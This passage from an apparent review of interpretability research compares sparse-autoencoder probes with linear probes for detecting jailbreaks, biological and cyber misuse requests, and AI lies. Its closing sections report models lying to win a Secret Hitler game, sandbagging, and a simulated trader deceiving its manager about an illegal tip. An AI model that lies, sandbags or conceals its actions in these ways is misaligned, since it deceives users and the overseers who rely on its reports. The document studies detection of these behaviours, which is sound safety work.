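The SAEs might have done badly because they were trained on the wrong kind of text. Gemma Scope already included SAEs for the chat model, but they were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. They could therefore lack latents for concepts that arise mainly in conversation.

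Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs entirely on conversations and also fine-tuned the existing ones, briefly continuing their training on new data. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used fine-tuning, which was quicker. The best single latent became much better, and in some cases came close to the ordinary probe even on the OOD prompts. Overall, though, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

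Smith and colleagues tried several variations, none of which made a clear difference. In one, they reset some latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing latents all represented other concepts and could not adapt. In another, they added the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data, which should have helped noticeably if the SAE's only problem was a lack of exposure to such prompts. They warn that the experiment may have been too noisy to reveal modest effects.

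Resetting latents improved the probes, but it also lowered the SAEs' automatic interpretability scores below those of the original chat SAEs. Smith and colleagues suggest that the new latents had too little training to become as interpretable as the ones they replaced. Anyone choosing an SAE by its interpretability score would have picked a worse one for this task.

### Probing the reconstruction

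A sparse SAE probe can fail because the SAE has lost the necessary information, or because the information is spread over more latents than the probe is allowed to use. To find out which, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x.

This probe has no limit on the number of latents. Since the reconstruction is x̂ = D f + c, its weighted sum is

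w·x̂ = Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + w·c

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Every active latent contributes, in proportion to how far its direction agrees with w. The only thing the probe cannot use is the reconstruction error, x − x̂. If it does worse than a probe on x, a restriction to a few latents can't be the cause.

The table gives the loss in performance from using the reconstruction.

| SAE | Training prompts | Test prompts of the familiar kind | OOD prompts |
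|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the AUROC falls from about 0.999 to about 0.951 with the original SAE and 0.960 with the fine-tuned one. The probe on the original SAE's reconstruction misorders about one pair of harmful and harmless prompts in 20, compared with one in a thousand for the probe on the full activation. An SAE can preserve nearly all the information needed to recognise the training jailbreaks and still lose some that helps with new ones, and testing only on familiar prompts would not reveal this.

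Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of this OOD loss, although it closed about half the gap for sparse probes. It may have helped mainly by concentrating the relevant information in fewer latents, and less by helping the SAE preserve more of it.

Smith and colleagues draw the natural conclusion that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Both probes were trained on familiar prompts, and the reconstruction might still separate the unfamiliar ones along a direction that the training data did not favor. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts could show whether the information was lost or the original probe used the wrong direction. In either case, a practitioner who has only the training prompts gets a worse detector from the reconstruction.

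### Why sparsity did not help

Smith and colleagues divide the patterns a probe can learn into three kinds. Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples, so it fails even on new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data but breaks when the kind of input changes. For example, the phrasing of one role-play jailbreak predicts harm perfectly until an attacker uses a different jailbreak. True signal predicts harm both in the original data and when the kind of input changes.

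The ordinary probe and the larger sparse probes were both nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind, so noise can't explain the results. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. They offer four reasons why this might have gone wrong.

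**Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts.** If so, a sparse probe would struggle even with a perfect SAE, which was also an objection to the study of 113 datasets. Harmfulness also depends on the labelers' values, although Smith and colleagues note that the ordinary probe's success would then be surprising. But complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe on the SAE's reconstruction could use every latent and still did worse than the ordinary probe, whereas with a perfect SAE it would have done just as well.

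One reader of the post suggested that the model might have its own concept that correlates closely with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent but differs from it. An SAE that found that concept would be working as intended, but would be worse at detecting what the benchmark measures. The reader proposed using probes to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, because the model's own concept should matter more for that task.

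**The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly.** A latent for violence might fire on it only in some contexts, or fire weakly on unrelated text. Single latents improved after fine-tuning, which supports this explanation because it shows that how well a latent matches a concept depends on how the SAE was trained. The "living room" latent that didn't fire on French text also supports it.

**The SAE may be missing some of the relevant directions.** A sparse probe would then have to approximate them with the available latents, which could fail on new inputs. The loss on reconstructions is the most direct evidence. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) adds that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error. The error therefore contains meaningful information as well as interference between concepts.

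An SAE can reconstruct activations well overall and still miss concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Nobody can make the same count in a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

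**Spurious patterns may have latents that are just as good as those for the true signal.** SAE training rewards reconstructing activations, regardless of whether a pattern will keep predicting harm in future data. A latent for one jailbreak's writing style could be as clear as a latent for violence, and limiting a probe to a few latents wouldn't favor the one for violence. If this were the main problem, removing the misleading latents by hand should fix it. Smith and colleagues say they had in effect already done this by cleaning the spurious patterns out of the data. The pruning experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues also recovered little on other tasks. But cleaning can remove only the patterns that someone notices, and pruning the latents in the jailbreak probe itself would be a direct test.

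Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of all four. Missing or badly learned concepts would be reasons to train better SAEs, but an inherently complicated concept would be a problem for any attempt to describe it with a few latents.

### Does the experiment test SAEs at all?

Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment mostly doesn't test interpretability, because sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even with a perfect SAE. He thought it instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He thought that in a fair test of interpretability, a person would use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones the probe may use.

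Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he would have been content if SAE probes had done slightly worse than ordinary ones. To him, a substantial gap suggested that either the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts or harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts. In either case, he thought doing worse on a task people care about counted against SAEs as a practical tool.

Marks is right that sparse probes performing worse is, by itself, weak evidence about the quality of an SAE. His objection applies much less to the reconstruction experiment, which does not restrict the number of latents. The two inputs in that experiment differ only in what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

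### How far the result reaches

The ordinary probe's OOD score was so close to 1.0 that no other method could have beaten it by a meaningful amount. The experiment could therefore show SAE probes doing worse or equally well, but not an advantage that appears only on harder problems. Detecting that would require a test on which the ordinary probe often makes mistakes.

The study also covers only one concept in one model, with two held-out jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues say they can't confidently extrapolate to every kind of unfamiliar input. No one designed the held-out jailbreaks to fool this probe, as an attacker might.

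The data cleaning also helped the ordinary probe somewhat. SAE latents had revealed differences in formatting and phrasing between HarmBench and Alpaca, which the team then removed. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned these differences and done worse on the OOD prompts. The team thinks it could probably have found them without SAEs, given more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults in datasets without using SAEs. The final comparison is fair for a practitioner who already has clean data, but it doesn't account for how SAEs helped clean the data.

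None of these limitations makes the original prediction correct, because the ordinary probe still generalized better to unfamiliar jailbreaks after the team tried several ways to improve the SAEs.

### The team's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research less priority "for the moment". They no longer believed that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They still planned to use SAEs, which they considered most promising for exploring mysterious failures in models, and they did not conclude that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They said they might return to the research if someone made real progress on the main flaws of SAEs.

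The team called the probing results from its jailbreak experiment disheartening but not enough to justify the change on their own. It also cited other negative findings on probing, steering and unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Not all of these findings were independent of the team, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the study on 113 datasets. The team was also troubled that SAEs had rarely beaten good baselines, and that many of those successes involved simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression (a pattern used for searching text). It argued that if SAEs were a large advance, convincing uses should have been easier to find.

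Smith and colleagues recommended that future work study why SAEs fall short on practical tasks, instead of continuing to seek better reconstructions from fewer active latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team criticised itself for spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction without knowing how small the error had to be for an SAE to become useful. It judged that the prediction about sparse probes and unfamiliar inputs "by and large seems to have been false", with one counterexample: SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on English-only data. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

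Nanda has been more enthusiastic about probes. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and said they were simple, boring and effective.

The team nevertheless released a larger collection of SAEs in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. As in the jailbreak study, the team trained each SAE on pretraining text and then fine-tuned a copy on the chat model's replies to real users' prompts. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped researchers would use the collection to develop defences against jailbreaks, among other problems. McDougall and colleagues assessed the SAEs on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, but not on detecting harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the new SAEs would close the gap. They write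 that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". One open problem they list is finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

The team's publications in 2026 have mostly been about other subjects. Google DeepMind reported in an informal update that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning contribute less. Other updates listed by Engels, who co-led the study on 113 datasets, cover simple agents that find differences in behaviour between models, and the filtering of fine-tuning data. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) examines how well people can follow the reasoning of a newer Google model. But Smith and Nanda have since supervised another project that uses SAEs.

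## Detecting dangerous biology across a whole text, where dictionary features came out ahead

Most of the comparisons so far used only one token per prompt. That was enough to detect harmful intent, probably because Gemma gathers information about the whole prompt at the end of the user's turn. But a property that shows up in only a few words of a long text may barely affect the activations at the last token, so a detector has to combine information from many tokens. SAE probes have had some of their best results in this setting, starting with the study of biology misuse that Bricken and colleagues published at Anthropic in October 2024. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

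### Anthropic's preliminary study

Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They trained them on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human". They used the middle layer of two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. They also included extra biology text in the SAEs' training data, which improved the latent-based classifiers on every test set except the human one.

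The study compared logistic regression on latents with logistic regression on raw activations. It also compared using only the last token with maximum pooling, which takes the highest value that each latent, or each entry of the raw activation, reaches anywhere in the prompt.

On the synthetic sets, maximum-pooled latents did best in both models, though Bricken and colleagues describe them as similar to raw activations, or perhaps slightly stronger, in the smaller model. On the human set, last-token classifiers beat maximum pooling in the smaller model, and raw activations slightly outperformed latents in Sonnet.

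The latent classifier's advantage was clearest on a synthetic set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into encodings such as base64. Its AUROC there was 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier, which means it ranked a harmless example above a harmful one in about 4% of pairs rather than 10%. Rewriting a harmless question about pneumonia in text-message spelling also changed the raw-activation classifier's label, while the latent classifier still labelled it correctly.

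This seems inconsistent with the "living room" latent, which didn't fire on French text. But the two SAEs were trained very differently, since the one behind the 0.96 was trained on a mix that was 90% biology. The Anthropic classifier could also use many latents, so it could still work if any one of them failed.

Part of the performance on the synthetic sets came from a flaw in the data. One latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts, and the classifier used it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. Harmless prompts in the training data contained these instructions more often than harmful ones. When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on three of the five synthetic sets, including the translated one, but hardly changed on the human set. So the difference in formatting had helped the classifier on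 the test where its lead was largest. The ordinary probe had also learned to use this difference, so it is hard to tell how much it affected the gap.

The latents made the flaw easy to find, but the classifier built on them was no more robust. Bricken and colleagues added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, and both classifiers labelled almost all 900 as harmless. An attack based on the raw entries with the largest weights produced only polite phrases of thanks, which rarely worked.

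Bricken and colleagues also trained a separate probe on the SAE's reconstruction error and gave its predicted probability to the classifier alongside the latents. This closed the gap where latents had done worse than raw activations. Surprisingly, the error alone did about as well as either latents or raw activations. They suggest that the L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves a remnant of every latent in the error. If so, a probe could succeed on the error without finding concepts that the SAE missed.

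They concluded that latents were competitive and had advantages in a few situations, but added a lot of complexity. They thought raw activations might be better where performance mattered most.

### Why the maximum suits latents

Maximum pooling treats latents and raw activations very differently, as a small example shows. Suppose activations have two entries, x₁ and x₂, and a concept is present when x₁ is much larger than x₂. A latent for it might have the strength

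f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2)

Take two texts of three tokens each. The concept appears on the second token of text A and nowhere in text B.

| Token | Activation in A | Latent in A | Activation in B | Latent in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Maximum | (3, 3) | 1 | (3, 3) | 0 |

The latent's maximum is 1 for text A and 0 for text B, so it keeps the brief signal. The maximum of the raw entries is (3, 3) for both texts, so no classifier could tell them apart from those values. In text A, pooling took one 3 from the second token and the other from the third, producing a combination that no token had. A concept usually lies along a direction that involves many entries, and taking each entry's maximum separately discards the information about which values occurred together in a token.

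Using only the last token would miss the concept in text A. Averaging the latent over the text gives 0.33, but the same brief signal would average 0.001 in a text of a thousand tokens.

But maximum pooling doesn't need an SAE. An ordinary probe can compute its weighted sum on every token and then take the highest score. With the weights (1, −1), the highest score is 3 in text A and 1 in text B. The raw activations fail in the table only because the pooling comes before the weighted sum. Bricken and colleagues used that order for their raw-activation baseline, so it was weaker than it needed to be.

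### A baseline that can choose its tokens

Kantamneni and colleagues made this objection after failing to reproduce the SAE advantage. They noted that individual entries of an activation are unlikely to mean anything on their own and reported that pooling them by maximum works poorly. For a fairer comparison, they trained an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to read as well as what to look for:

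score = softmax(X·q) · (X·v)

X holds the activations of all the tokens, one per row, and q and v are vectors that the probe learns. X·v gives every token a score for the concept. X·q gives every token a relevance, which the softmax turns into positive weights that add up to 1. For token t the weight is

aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

and the score for the text is the weighted average Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v). If q and v are both (1, −1) in the example above, the second token of text A gets 95% of the weight. The scores are 2.84 for text A and 0.58 for text B.

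Kantamneni and colleagues then ran three comparisons on a sample of their 113 datasets, with 128 latents in each SAE probe. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the tasks when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes used maximum pooling and the baselines still used the last token. In the third comparison, the researchers used validation scores to choose between last-token and pooled probes for both methods, and included the attention-pooled probe among the baselines. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

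These percentages are based on very few wins. The paper gives a sample size of 60 but lists scores for 46 tasks, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The scores are more informative. The table shows four of the tasks and the average over all 46, using the SAE with an L0 of 408.

| Task | Ordinary probe, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, maximum pooling | Attention-pooled probe |
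|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this tweet hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is this New York location in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.867 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

On the hate-speech task, a pooled SAE probe beat an ordinary last-token probe by 0.066, but the attention-pooled probe beat both. On average, pooling raised the SAE probe's score by about 0.005 and the raw-activation probe's by about 0.006. The SAE probe trailed by roughly 0.015 whether both probes used pooling or neither did.

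Pooling can also hurt performance. For example, a model can represent whether two sentences mean the same thing only after it has processed both, so maximum pooling adds values from earlier tokens that can't contain the answer.

Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's prompts, and they acknowledge that the biology task may be one of the few on which SAE probes really win. Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention-based pooling as a possible improvement for both methods but did not report testing it.

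### Pooling without an SAE

Work on a different kind of misuse shows how much pooling alone matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes read raw activations rather than SAE features. Most were trained on short prompts, then tested on harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of code.

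A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these long attacks. An attention-pooled probe, which first passed each activation through a small neural network, missed 88%. Another probe took attention-weighted averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and kept the highest. It missed 3% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

The attention probe failed because its weights must add up to 1. Suppose the relevance of the one harmful token is 5 higher than that of every other token. Its weight is then e⁵ (about 148) times as large as each of theirs. That is 60% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only about 0.015% in a text of a million. Taking a maximum avoids this dilution, but gives every extra token another chance to cause a false alarm. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the weighted average in a trained attention probe with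 a maximum, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

In theory, attention should cope with long texts better than this. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model, an attention classifier can find a signal on a few tokens even when the signal is far too weak for average pooling to detect. The required signal strength grows only with √(log L), where L is the number of tokens. But the proof assumes the best possible q and v, and training a probe on short texts doesn't select for them. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks.

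Anthropic's later detector for harmful outputs also uses raw activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes whose scores are smoothed over consecutive tokens, so an isolated spike doesn't raise an alarm.

### OpenAI's comparison on GPT-4o

The most thorough of the other positive results comes from Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, they used GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 latents, 64 of them active per token. The probes had to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and positive film reviews. The SAE probes applied maximum pooling and kept the 1,000 latents that differed most between the classes.

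These pooled probes beat an ordinary last-token probe on every task except film reviews, where they did worse when training data was scarce. Tillman and Mossing think the last token carries most of the information about a review's sentiment, and an SAE probe that read only that token did better than the pooled one.

They also tried "prompted probing". They added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, ran the model on the combined text, and trained an ordinary probe on the last token. The question presumably leads the model to collect the relevant information at that token. Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples and roughly matched the SAE probes when data was plentiful. Combining the two methods improved results little. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probing when running the model again is practical, and SAE probes when it isn't.

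The second recommendation depends on which raw-activation probes the SAE probes were compared with. Maximum pooling of raw entries lowered the ordinary probe's performance, and averaging the activations did much worse than reading the last token. Tillman and Mossing didn't test an attention-pooled probe or the highest score of a token-by-token probe, although they mention that Kantamneni and colleagues had found attention-based probes helpful. Their results show that SAE probes beat the simplest way of reading raw activations, but not how they compare with stronger methods.

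Tillman and Mossing's generalisation tests also went against the Anthropic result. SAE probes trained on English passages matched last-token probes on English but did worse than them on other languages. The two methods generalised about equally well from single messages to conversations. Tillman and Mossing had fine-tuned their SAE on chat data but not on task-specific data, whereas Anthropic's SAE had been trained mostly on biology text.

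As a check, they repeated the maximum pooling on the encoder's weighted sums, before the step that sets all but the strongest latents to zero, and the probes did equally well. So sparsity made no visible difference. The benefit came from taking the maximum along half a million directions the SAE had learned, many of which presumably line up with concepts better than raw entries do.

### Smaller or weaker positive results

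Kantamneni and colleagues questioned the safety result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That paper used Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic posts in several languages, among other tasks. Its thresholding method recorded a 1 for any latent whose total strength over the text exceeded 1. Because a latent's strength is never negative, one strong firing is enough to pass the threshold, so the method preserves brief signals much as taking the maximum does.

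In the main result, dictionary features scored a macro F1 above 0.8, higher than both the word-count baseline and the last-token probe. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score between 0 and 1, and macro F1 averages that score over the classes.

Even this weak baseline scored nearly as well as the latents in the detailed results for toxic posts. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the latents scored 0.794 and the raw activations 0.792. Gallifant and colleagues list twelve such comparisons, covering two models, three layers, and posts in the original language or in English translation. The latents were ahead in seven, behind in four and tied in one, and neither method led by more than 0.014. The latents had a clearer lead of around 0.05 in another of their experiments, which varied the amount of training data, so the advantage evidently depends a great deal on the set-up.

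A 48-hour hackathon project in 2026 also tested SAE probes on models that design proteins, using them to classify whether a design resembled virulent or benign proteins. The participants had 275 sequences and held out 55 for testing, making sure that closely related proteins didn't appear in both the training and test sets. The best SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.817 ± 0.10, 0.054 above the probe on raw activations from the same part of the model. The uncertainty is nearly twice that lead, and raw activations did better in most of the other parts of the two models they tried, so the result is too weak to favor either method.

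Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports a more favourable commercial result. SAE probes trained on synthetic data to find personal information in text generalised to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire is an interpretability company and built the system for a customer, so it had an interest in the method's success. But moving from synthetic to real data is a demanding test, and Google DeepMind's team also made personal information the one exception to its judgement that SAE probes generalise no better than ordinary ones.

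### How much of the advantage belongs to the SAE?

Bricken et al. and Tillman and Mossing each tested latents and raw activations with and without maximum pooling. But both studies took the maximum of each raw entry separately, so neither shows how latents compare with raw activations that are pooled well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that Gallifant et al. and Kantamneni et al. both examined pooling, so its presence alone can't explain why they disagree.

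The best available estimate of how much pooling contributes comes from Kantamneni and colleagues' comparisons on a single set of tasks. Pooling gave the SAE probes eight more wins, but five of those disappeared once the baselines could pool too, and no advantage remained in average scores. So for ordinary classification tasks with plenty of labelled data, most of the apparent benefit of SAE probes on whole texts came from using more tokens.

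On Anthropic's biology classification task, dictionary features led the ordinary probe by 0.06 on translated and encoded text, and some of that lead may be real. The way the probe pooled raw entries handicapped it, but nobody has published a comparison on those prompts with a better baseline. The near-tie on the human set suggests that the lead would be smaller in practice.

SAEs may still have an advantage when labels are scarce. An attention-pooled probe has to learn which tokens to weight from the labelled examples, while an SAE supplies features that already work when you take their maximum across tokens. When Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on a few spam emails and many ordinary ones, attention probes had lower AUROCs than the other probes. Kantamneni and colleagues ran experiments with scarce data but used only the last token, so their results don't show whether SAEs have this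 advantage across a whole text. The natural comparison would be an ordinary probe that scores each token and keeps the maximum, since it has only one direction to learn.

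## Detecting lies and deception

Lies are harder to label than requests for help with a weapon, which a person can usually recognize from the prompt alone. The same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the speaker believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, which makes it hard to know whether any detector works. A probe needs these labeled examples for both training and testing, while an SAE whose features have good text descriptions would need them only for testing, so it seems SAEs could have an advantage in detecting deception.

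### What counts as a lie

A model that writes "the Earth is flat" may have the fact wrong, or it may have the correct information but be following an instruction to lie. It may also be playing a flat-earther at the user's request, or misleading someone to reach a goal. The text can be identical in all these cases.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. This excludes honest mistakes but doesn't require intent to deceive. Role-play is a borderline case, because a model playing a character may in some sense take on the character's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each statement with the beliefs of the model's default assistant persona, so a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the earth is flat. The paper uses this standard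 because users receive the same falsehood whatever the reason behind it.

An agent can strategically deceive its user without making a false statement, by leaving something out or answering vaguely. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, therefore covers concealment and equivocation as well as falsification.

Labeling a statement as a lie also requires evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds in *Telling FIBS*. The conversation may already contain the fact that the model later contradicts, for example in a tool's output. The model may give one answer under neutral conditions and another under pressure. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. Unless the fact is well known, a reader can spot the falsehood from the transcript alone only in the first case.

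Most training sets cover just one of these situations. Typically, researchers tell a model to lie and label whatever follows as deceptive. This makes labels easy to produce, but the deceptive label always coincides with the instruction to lie, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction.

A model fine-tuned to say something false may not be lying. A model trained to call the sky green may come to believe it, or may repeat it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A lie detector that does not flag such a model may therefore be correct.

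### Apollo Research's probes

Many later studies test the linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). To train one of them, they took true statements of fact and placed each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. The statement stays the same, so the activations differ only because of the instruction. They fitted a logistic regression to activations from all but the end of each statement, presumably because a model that intended to lie would have departed from the truth by then. To train another probe, they used short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

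Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, reuse four of Apollo's datasets. One contains role-play. Two follow a simulated stock trader who acts on an illegal tip. The first of these covers the trader's report to a manager, and the second covers the trader's later confirmation. The fourth dataset covers sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

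Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

The code set the threshold incorrectly. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary responses have 200 tokens that all score 0.1, while the other two have 5 tokens that all score 0.9. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score above 0.1, so the pooled threshold is 0.1. Both short responses exceed it, and the false-alarm rate is 2% instead of 1%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC.

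### Latents with "deception" in their labels

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tried to find lies without labelled examples by searching an SAE's feature labels for words such as "deception". It elicited the lies with an adapted version of the party game Secret Hitler. The model joins in the sixth round as the secret leader of the Fascists, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It can admit the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

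In a Gemma Scope SAE, four latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy activated reliably.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 hand-picked latents from a Goodfire SAE, and the model kept lying. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. They report a few exceptions in their appendix. Turning down three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text, and turning up a latent for people falling for tricks could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't.

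Either a bad label or a missing feature could explain the inactive latents. With a bad label, the SAE has a latent that fires when the model lies, but it is described as something else, as with the mislabelled Italy latent. Testing the latents on labelled lies would reveal it. If the feature is missing, no latent or small group of latents tracks lying, and better descriptions can't help. An SAE probe trained on labelled lies could distinguish these explanations. If it worked, the latents must contain the information. If it failed where an ordinary probe on the same activations succeeded, the problem would be the SAE.

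DeLeeuw and colleagues raise both possibilities but didn't run this test. The labels may even have been accurate. A latent for "deception and betrayal" may fire on text about betrayal, while a model lying about its loyalties tends to write about trust and honesty. That would also explain why the banana latent worked, since it only had to control a topic.

The evidence is preliminary. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and didn't train an ordinary probe on the same lies. They report more success with unlabelled latents on 149 prompts about insider trading, where the latents separated two groups of responses. But the responses in one group carried out the trade and those in the other were mostly refusals, so the latents separated compliance from refusal rather than lies from honesty. The latents that differed most between the groups concerned topics such as securities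 regulation and quantity fields in structured data.

### Latents and raw activations on the same lies

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared SAE latents with raw activations on the same deception data. They used layer 31 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents. They trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and dishonest replies, and tested on four sets from Liars' Bench, which contains several kinds of lies by open-weight models.

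The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression. The "transferred" probes were trained on DolusChat. The "same-set" probes were trained on half of each test set and read the end of a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

| What the model lies about | Transferred, raw activations | Transferred, latents | Same-set, raw activations | Same-set, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
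| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The transferred probes hardly worked with either input, so their similar scores are weak evidence about SAEs. The same-set scores are more informative because most are well above chance. On these, latents and raw activations never differ by more than 0.03. This SAE evidently kept nearly all the information about these lies that a linear classifier could use, as the Gemma SAEs did with familiar jailbreaks. If the same is true of the SAEs in *The Secret Agenda*, the information was probably in latents with other labels.

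Moustafa and colleagues expected sparse latents to isolate deception more cleanly, but found no overall gain. They suggest that latents helped somewhat in the harmful contexts, but the gain was mainly in the share of lies that some probes caught at a fixed threshold. On denials of hazardous knowledge, all seven kinds of probe they tried had a lower AUROC with latents. Direct evidence on deception is limited. This comparison covers one SAE at one layer of one model, and they didn't test whether the small differences were statistically significant.

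### Lie type and layer

The choice of layer can make a much larger difference. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. The probes performed near chance in early layers, did best about two-thirds of the way through the model, and declined slightly after that.

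Moustafa and colleagues found no such consistent pattern in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. They compared layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. From the earlier layer to the later one, the ordinary probe's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model itself, but fell from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers in harmful contexts. It barely changed on denials of hazardous knowledge, going from 0.14 to 0.13.

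An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe ranks the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in 87% of pairs. Its scores do track these lies, but in the wrong direction. Moustafa and colleagues think the model represents plain fabrications and safety-driven denials in opposite ways. The labels may also explain part of the result. A model that denies knowing how to make a weapon may in effect be refusing, and a probe could easily score a refusal as normal, honest behaviour. Cooney and colleagues also report noisy labels in the harmful-context data.

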